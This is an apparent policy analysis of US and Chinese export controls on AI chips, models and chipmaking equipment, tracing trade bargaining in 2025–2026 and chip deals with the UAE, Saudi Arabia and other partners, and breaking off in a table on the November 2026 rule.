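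Chinese developers are trying to use weaker hardware instead. ByteDance and others have linked large numbers of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip that American rules allow, and found that the linked chips can do the first stage of training for small models. Their limited memory makes them a poor substitute for data-centre chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports orders for more than 10 million of them, although Beijing may block bulk purchases of these too. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, but Chinese AI chips remain in short supply.

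### Company sales and AI technology

Beijing also restricts what Chinese AI companies can sell to foreigners. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, for more than $2 billion. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. In April, after the sale had closed, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo it.

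According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning and a way to build leverage before the summit, because a completed deal is hard to reverse. The companies still separated, and Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again.

China claimed authority over Meta's deal for Manus because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. BIS reasons similarly when it judges a Singaporean subsidiary by its Chinese parent. Beijing has also required Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to get government approval before accepting American investment. These rules keep technology under Chinese control, but they make it harder for founders to raise money abroad or sell their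 companies.

Since 2001 China's Commerce Ministry has also kept a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It added certain algorithms in 2020, after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, banning exports of six and requiring licences for the other 17. The bans would cover models trained on what China classes as "core data" and some tools for generating malicious code.

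For large models, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

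The United States used the same figure of 10^26 in its control on model weights, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese model took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, a fifth of that threshold, but that four Chinese models already have more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover many more, because the draft does not say whose rankings count.

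Whether a licence is needed would also depend on how the technology leaves China. Foreigners could keep using a Chinese model through a website or app without a licence. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though the licence could be automatic if the Chinese company runs the servers itself. The controls would not apply to weights that a developer has already published, and new open releases could qualify for automatic licences.

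The catalogue was still a draft in early December, but since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Companies must also register when a foreigner takes control of the technology, so a company in Manus's position would now have to report the deal in advance.

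*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that automatic licensing means "immediate approval upon filing" and that most AI technology can still leave freely. But the ministry could later slow those approvals, as it has with minerals, and put pressure on foreign companies that rely on Chinese models. It would have less leverage than with minerals, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

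## Trading controls in the US-China negotiations of 2025 and 2026

Before 2025 American officials generally refused to discuss chip controls in trade talks, arguing that they could not exchange a security measure for commercial gains. They gave up that position after China restricted exports of rare earths. From then until December 2026 the two governments repeatedly imposed new controls on each other and suspended them in return for concessions.

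### From the April tariffs to the London talks

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from around the world. China retaliated, and on 4 April it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. On 9 April Trump raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. The same day, as Rhodium Group points out, BIS sent Nvidia the letter that stopped sales of the H20. By July BIS had still not published the letter's requirement as a rule, so the administration could drop it without amending any regulation.

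In May 2025, negotiators in Geneva agreed to reduce the tariffs, and China agreed to ease its rare-earth controls. As the talks were ending, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Beijing said the warning undermined the agreement. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the American trade negotiators knew the warning was coming.

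Accounts differ on why China's rare earth exports stopped. CSIS reports that they slowed after the April licensing rule and ceased in mid-May, after the Huawei warning. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) treats the stoppage as retaliation for the tariffs. If CSIS is right, an American export control helped cause the shortage that Washington then had to negotiate to end. Because China required licences for exports to every country, manufacturers in Europe and Japan also lost supplies.

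The United States responded in late May with restrictions of its own. BIS restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Washington also revoked some Chinese students' visas, according to *Escalate or Stabilize?* by Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Larkin also counts the H20 ban among these responses, but Nvidia received the letter about it a month before the Geneva talks.

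In London in June, China promised to license rare-earth exports to American companies. The United States withdrew the software and ethane restrictions, restored the suspended licences and said that Chinese students were welcome. According to CSIS, Washington also promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China. Apart from that promise and the H20, the United States conceded only measures it had introduced a few weeks earlier. China also gave up little, since it kept the April licensing rule and promised only to approve more applications. Larkin found that some American companies were still waiting for rare-earth licences months later.

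### The H20 licences

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again.

American officials contradicted each other about whether allowing H20 sales was part of the London bargain. Just after the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States had allowed the sales in return for rare-earth magnets, and officials said for the first time that they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip. China called the decision to allow the sales unilateral and said it had not asked for it.

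Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts. Lutnick needed to show that the United States had received something for the chips, while Beijing did not want to owe a concession or look dependent on Nvidia. The letter went out on the day of the tariff increase, which fits the claim that the ban was a bargaining measure. But BIS could also have restricted the H20 because the chip runs trained models well, a common argument for banning it after DeepSeek's success.

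In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. Bessent called this "the model and the beta test" for other industries. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher quoted by Gordon, considered the payment an add-on to a decision the administration had already made as part of the trade truce.

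Beijing treated Nvidia's chips with suspicion rather than as a concession it had won. Officials warned companies doing government-related work against using them, and regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained security risks. They did so after Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, suggested building location tracking into chips to catch smugglers.

### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

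The June understanding began to weaken in mid-September, when the United States added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List. China opened an anti-dumping investigation into certain American analog chips and a separate investigation into American treatment of China's chip industry. Negotiators meeting in Madrid still reached a framework agreement on TikTok.

On 29 September BIS issued its 50 per cent ownership rule, known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a subsidiary. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a subsidiary and another owns 20, the subsidiary needs the same licences as they do. The Entity List then had about 3,400 entries, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese. The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* cites an estimate by the research firm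 Kharon that the rule could affect thousands more companies.

BIS presented the rule as closing a loophole, but China saw it as a large new control introduced during negotiations. On 9 October China announced its own rules on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths and added 14 companies to its unreliable entity list. Trump threatened the 100 per cent tariff the next day.

Both sides then backed down. Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025), the United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent in exchange for more Chinese help stopping the flow of fentanyl. It also paused the Affiliates Rule and an investigation of Chinese shipbuilding. China paused its October controls for a year and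 promised to buy American soybeans, sorghum, oil and gas.

China made a further concession in November 2025 by suspending its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban before the 2025 tariffs, in response to the Biden administration's chip controls. Those controls stayed in force, so on this point Washington ended up better off than when Trump took office. However, exporters still need licences and China still bans exports to American military users, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

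Some had speculated that Trump would also offer Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the leaders did not specifically discuss them. China's Commerce Ministry reported a consensus on "handling individual cases involving relevant companies", but did not name the companies.

### The H200 and the payments for licences

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. China made no known concession in return. The H200 also has far more computing power than the chip at issue in July:

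15,824 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7 times the TPP of an H20

To collect this payment, the administration combined an export licensing rule with an import duty instead of asking Nvidia for a share of its sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the two measures as working together. BIS's January rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and an American laboratory has to test them first. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to ship H200s directly from Taiwan to China. The chips therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent import duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are the only chips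 that both qualify for the easier licences and are subject to the duty.

A 25 per cent payment on the $2.4 billion of licensed Chinese sales that Nvidia reported for one quarter of 2026 would be roughly $600 million. A duty could come to a different amount, because it would apply to the chip's value at import rather than its sale price in China.

CNAS also worked out how many chips BIS's cap on Chinese sales would allow. It estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them in the United States, and half of that is

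2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

or about 890,000 with AMD's chips included. By May 2026 the United States had approved 879,000, almost the whole amount. BIS had described its review as case by case, but in practice it seems to have approved nearly everything that the cap allowed.

These payments face two legal objections. The US constitution bans taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act forbids the government to charge fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of licence applications. The 15 per cent payment on the H20 is hard to defend against the first objection, because companies would owe it only on chips they export. The government might answer that Nvidia and AMD agreed to it, but they could not get the licences otherwise. It could also argue that a share of revenue differs from a fee for processing an application, though the payment was a condition of getting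 the licence.

The H200 arrangement is easier to defend legally, because a duty on goods entering the country is an ordinary import tariff and the government charges it separately from the licence application. CNAS suggests that the testing requirement may serve partly as a way around the ban on export taxes. A court could still decide that the duty is in substance an export tax, since these chips enter the United States mainly to be re-exported. The question might never reach a court, because the companies with the most obvious grounds to sue are also applying for licences.

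Just Security proposes that Congress amend the act if it wants BIS to charge for licences. The State Department already charges arms exporters a registration fee. A published fee like that would pay for faster processing, whereas a percentage of sales gives the government a financial interest in approving licences.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Beijing made little use of the H200 offer at first. Customs officials reportedly told agents in January that the chips could not enter China, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS thought this ambiguity would help China bargain before Trump's visit, then planned for April.

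When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade to manage tariffs and purchases, but Greer said they had not discussed chip controls. On 31 May BIS published its statement that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for AI chips. In Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson objected to the statement but announced no countermeasures. China had responded much more harshly to the warning about Huawei's chips a year earlier, at least by CSIS's account.

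Xi visited Washington in September. On the 23rd, Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would run until 10 January 2027. He said China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but had fallen short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The short extension let Washington wait for those purchases before agreeing to a longer one.

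Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) reports that the United States refused in Washington to negotiate its chip controls and that the leaders made no progress on rare earths. If both this account and Greer's are accurate, China put chips back on the agenda between May and September. It may have done so to limit further controls, which would be consistent with Trivium China's view that Beijing no longer prioritizes relaxing the old ones.

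The summit's commercial results were also less definite than they first appeared. Cyprus Mail describes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods as agreed, but The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) says the two sides agreed to discuss them. According to NDTV, the first accounts of the next summit, in November, still gave no date for the cuts to begin.

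### Shenzhen and the November chip rule

On 9 November BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January, to match the truce. The law firm Dechert points out in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again. A week after the extension, BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

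China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, saying that the rule deviated from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this complaint, because neither government has published a promise by Trump to stop issuing new controls. If any such promise was only implicit, as CSIS says of the June 2025 deal, each side can describe its scope differently.

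In Shenzhen, the leaders avoided a public argument about the rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for cooperation on AI safety but did not mention chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government has explained how it would enforce this.

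On 24 November, the day after Nvidia reinstated Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Trump had helped to bring Huang back, and Frankel writes in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick* that he phoned into the board meeting to demand it. Beijing may have taken this as a sign that Trump would restrain his officials. But China had already extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth rules earlier in the month, so it may simply have been extending the rest of the truce.

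The new date also keeps the minerals suspension in place for 17 days after the truce is due to end. If the talks fail, China can see whether Washington restores the Affiliates Rule before deciding whether to bring back the ban.

More disputes followed within days. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. It had turned to other tariff laws after a Supreme Court ruling on Trump's emergency tariffs. On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged robots and their parts would require licences from 29 December. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* lists thresholds that include a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour. Chinese companies made 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times'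 *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. The controls could therefore give Beijing another measure to offer to suspend in negotiations, although it justified them on security grounds.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. As of early December, there was no agreement to extend the truce beyond 10 January. The Affiliates Rule, China's October 2025 rare-earth rules and an additional 24 per cent Chinese tariff on American goods are set to return at that point, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*.

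### Should export controls be negotiable?

Critics argue that a government that trades away security controls cannot expect others to believe in them. Just Security expects Chinese negotiators to press for more once they see that controls are open to discussion. CSIS adds that allies will hesitate to adopt unpopular restrictions if Washington might later abandon its own. Some critics object especially to the payments. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that they made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee".

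Defenders say the deals restored mineral shipments when factories were running short. They also argue that selling some chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to it, while Bessent said he did not want Huawei to set the standard in other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

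The claim about minerals has the most support. China promised to issue rare-earth licences in June 2025, after Washington had restricted exports of software and ethane, and it suspended its October rules after Trump threatened the 100 per cent tariff. But these deals combined tariffs, farm purchases and export controls, so the sequence doesn't show how much any single measure contributed. Washington had also helped cause the shortages through the April tariffs and probably the Huawei warning. It similarly issued the Affiliates Rule shortly before China announced the October rules. A fair account of what the bargaining achieved has to subtract the harm caused by the measures that made it necessary.

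The restored supply is also insecure, because the April 2025 licensing system remains in force and China can slow approvals at any time. China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony only for exports to the United States, so Japan does not benefit directly.

The evidence gives less support to the argument about dependence. Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips enough to pay high prices for H200 servers, but their government has limited the purchases. Before BIS issued its H200 rule in January 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In November Bessent himself described a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips.

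The two defences also undermine each other. A customer who has seen a supplier cut off chips to gain leverage has good reason to look for another supplier. Rhodium Group argued in July 2025 that Chinese companies had learned to do so from three years of controls, and that one round of H20 licences would not change their minds. Beijing had issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations.

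The critics are right that trading controls can weaken them, but the damage has been uneven. The length of time that each measure lasted before the two sides suspended or withdrew it gives some idea of what was negotiable:

| Measure | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| American curbs on chip-design software and ethane | A few weeks |
| China's October 2025 rules on rare earths | About four weeks, mostly before they took effect |
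| Affiliates Rule | Six weeks |
| American ban on H20 sales | About three months |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Eleven months |
| China's April 2025 rare-earth licensing | Still in force |
| American controls on the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Still in force after four years |

The two governments mostly traded recent measures and kept the older ones they considered essential. Washington loosened its restrictions on chips as powerful as the H200 after more than three years, but not as part of any published deal with Beijing. Pressure from Nvidia and the hope of revenue explain that decision at least as well as Chinese bargaining does. A year after the H200 announcement, Washington still has no licence policy favourable to Blackwell chips, so the shift towards ever more powerful exports that critics feared has been limited so far.

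The bargaining in 2025 also did not prevent new American controls. BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026 despite the approaching summit, and China kept its minerals ban suspended. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' strongest claim, that controls lose all credibility once they are traded.

Beijing has better grounds to doubt American assurances. The Huawei warning came within days of the Geneva agreement, and the Affiliates Rule came about three months after the London talks. In 2026 BIS tightened its position again within weeks of the Beijing summit and within two months of the Washington one. In the bargaining model described earlier, this raises q, the chance that a target suffers further harm even after it concedes. China would then have less reason to offer lasting concessions and more reason to grant them for a few months at a time, as it has done with minerals.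 A new Congress takes office in January, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, so Trump may find it even harder to promise restraint. American negotiators can make the same complaint about China, which announced its robot controls two weeks before the Miami meeting.

The evidence on allies is thinner. Chatham House argues that changing American rules make it difficult for companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, which is plausible. CSIS overstates the contrast with the past when it says that the United States never used export controls as bargaining chips. Frankel points out that in 2018 Trump said he was working with Xi to lift a ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had violated US sanctions. That episode did not end allied cooperation, since the Netherlands introduced new controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. Samsung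 and TSMC also paused some shipments to China after the November 2026 rule. They may have done so only because the foreign direct product rule exposes them to American penalties, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether their governments support the policy.

Just Security recommends that Washington state which controls are not negotiable and bargain only with the rest. This would make US assurances clearer, but the H20 chip shows why the distinction is hard to maintain. Officials restricted the chip, let everyone assume the reason was security, and later described the restriction as a bargaining measure.

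How much a government gives up by trading away a control also depends on what the control was for. Lifting the ethane restriction gave China nothing of military value. The Affiliates Rule was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries, and its suspension has left them able to do so for more than a year.

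## Chip access as an offer and a condition for partner countries

The United States can offer AI chips to friendly governments as well as withhold them from China. The Biden administration tried to set terms for every country in a single rule. The Trump administration has dealt with governments separately, approving far more chips for some than that rule would have allowed and placing new restrictions on others.

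### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. The rest of the world was in the middle tier, including Israel, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

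BIS capped each country in the middle tier at 790 million TPP through 2027. In H100s, this is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Data-centre operators could also apply to build outside the country caps. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain partner countries could get one authorisation for data centres almost anywhere, while others needed authorisation for specified locations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that approved operators would have had to meet basic security standards from January 2026.

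The rule was a poor inducement. Poland and Singapore had not needed licences before, so Washington was offering them only part of the access it was taking away. A Polish company would also have faced a limit that its German competitors in the EU single market did not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes protests from industry, partners and allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

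The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In July 2026 BIS relied on its worldwide licence requirement to control chips going to the UAE, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS deleted the tiers and caps in November. It kept the worldwide scope that the rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so it can still claim authority over these chips wherever they go.

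### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Two days after dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration agreed on a technology partnership with the UAE. The two countries planned a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

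The first large chip approvals took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, the UAE's main AI company, and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If each of these counts as one B300, at about 56,000 TPP, then each company's allowance comes to

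35,000 × 56,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 124,000

That number of H100s is about two and a half times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country through 2027, although approved American operators could have built beyond it.

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Saudi Arabia had pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and the UAE $1.4 trillion, the latter according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by ServerNews, a Russian trade site. The UAE's pledge is more than twice its annual economic output, so it would take many years to fulfil, and some of the investment might have happened anyway. G42 had reportedly made a more specific concession earlier by agreeing to stop working with China in return for American AI technology.

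In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a better position than any other Gulf state. It moved the country into a more favourable export group and published a list of organisations there that can receive AI chips without a licence:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
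| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Rules on Chinese users still apply |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | Approval continues only if they "become U.S. companies" or BIS renews it |
| MGX, an investment company | No | BIS will review its applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | They can apply to join the list |

The UAE's reward included more than chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also made it easier for approved recipients to buy some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power.

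According to Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS explained the upgrade by citing the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. This suggests Washington was rewarding military help as well as trying to keep chips away from China. It is hard to tell how much of that help the offer of chips secured, because the UAE had its own strong reasons to support the United States against Iran.

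The expiry date gives Washington another chance to bargain with G42 in 2027. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS has not defined "become US companies", so G42 cannot be sure how much it would have to change. BIS could use that vagueness to ask for more than it first intended.

The negotiations have also raised a possible conflict of interest. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had disclosed $263 million from the sale of a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Middle Eastern investors, including some from the UAE, had announced plans to invest $500 million in the company for a 49 per cent stake. This does not show that the money influenced the chip decision, but a country-by-country deal is more open to such suspicions than a published cap that applies to more than a hundred countries.

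### What the Gulf states have received so far

Construction in Abu Dhabi has moved quickly, but only a small part of the campus is close to opening. Khazna, the company building it, said in August 2026 that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, which would provide 4 per cent of the planned 5 gigawatts, and expected to hand over capacity to customers that year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Khazna has an interest in reassuring customers, and progress on the buildings does not show how many of the licensed chips have arrived.

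The war with Iran has also changed the plan. Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran named the new campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE now intends to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. An American promise of chips does not protect the buildings that house them, and the risk of attack may make other governments less willing to concentrate so much computing power in the Gulf.

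Saudi Arabia's plans exceed its licences by even more. Humain has said its projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, with Elon Musk's xAI as the first customer of a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Particle News' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*. The November 2025 authorisation covers roughly 6 per cent of those GPUs. Humain will need further approvals, so Washington keeps considerable influence over how fast the company grows.

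### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies can propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data-centre equipment with models and applications, and the government can help finance them. A country that buys a whole package would find it harder to switch to Chinese suppliers later. Buyers take on obligations through their contracts and any export licences the packages need, but the programme itself does not bind foreign governments.

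Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Israel, Australia and the UAE attended the first meeting. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, Qatar, Sweden, the Philippines and Kazakhstan among those that had joined by June. The European Union, Germany and Greece signed in June, and by September the group had 24 signatories. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing. American officials said in January that talks with Saudi Arabia were at an early stage.

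A UAE minister said joining Pax Silica would bring his country faster reviews of its investments in the United States, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Washington has also promised members a "Pax Pass" to speed shipments of AI goods through Panama.

The commitments on the other side are weak. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that the founding declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to bind its signatories as one would. In June 2026, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* described the group as still based on declarations of principle.

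Ten members went a little further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which proposes five working groups and reaffirms cooperation on enforcing members' "respective policies" to protect technology. That wording lets each government keep its own policies. The Netherlands and the European Union did not sign.

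Membership does not protect a country from American controls either. The day after Singapore signed, BIS named it in a rule as a place from which companies were too likely to divert chips to China. Israel also signed, as Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports, and the same rule made business harder for its chip designers.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict equipment

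Washington has pressed partners hardest over chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies could sell China the tools that American companies are barred from selling. BIS acted alone when it restricted American equipment in October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that the long-term effect would depend largely on whether allies adopted similar rules.

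The Dutch government had already given way to heavy American pressure once, in 2019, when it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on further restrictions but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, without naming China as the target, and new Dutch licence requirements took effect in September.

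In October 2023 BIS added more equipment to the US control list, apparently to match the new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes. This made it harder for companies in any of the three countries to pick up sales that the other two countries' controls had blocked.

The three sets of rules still left China with useful equipment. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have more than 300 running. They can make advanced chips, including Huawei's, on these older machines by exposing each wafer several times, though this costs more and causes more defects. The Netherlands and Japan also let their companies service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while American toolmakers are not allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will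 the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to close these gaps with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2026. The bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV, to anyone in China. It would also restrict equipment and servicing for SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. An amendment removed a similar ban on tools that etch chips at very low temperatures.

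Washington would first try to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt equivalent controls. Under the Senate version, it would have 150 days after the bill became law to do so, extendable by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign equipment itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and its supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said on 25 November that she expected them to succeed (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). On the same day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill. Congress had not passed it by the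 end of the month.

The Dutch government has little reason to give in early, because ASML would lose much the same Chinese business whether The Hague or Washington imposed the controls. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. IO+ reports estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales are at risk, far more than the usually cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue. By agreeing, the Dutch government would mainly keep formal control of the licences.

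The bill would give allies one assurance by stopping future presidents from loosening the American equipment controls on their own. A Dutch company would then be less likely to give up sales that an American rival later won. Allies have reason to worry about this, because Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China while it was asking ASML to sell less there.

Critics say the bill could backfire even if allies comply. Chinese engineers might take apart and copy machines that ASML could no longer service, and ASML's chief financial officer argues that China would develop its own technology faster. Beijing has also adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished in China for obeying another country's law. Supporters reply that China plans to replace ASML anyway and that continued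 sales would only help it do so.

### What the November 2026 rule asks of partners

The restrictions on remote access apply to data centres everywhere, but BIS also used the November rule to treat several partners differently:

| Country | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | A licence for AI chips, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports shipments monthly |
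| UAE | A licence for AI chips, unless BIS has approved every recipient and user in advance |
| Israel | No new licence for importing chips, but designers of data-centre chips need BIS's full approval |

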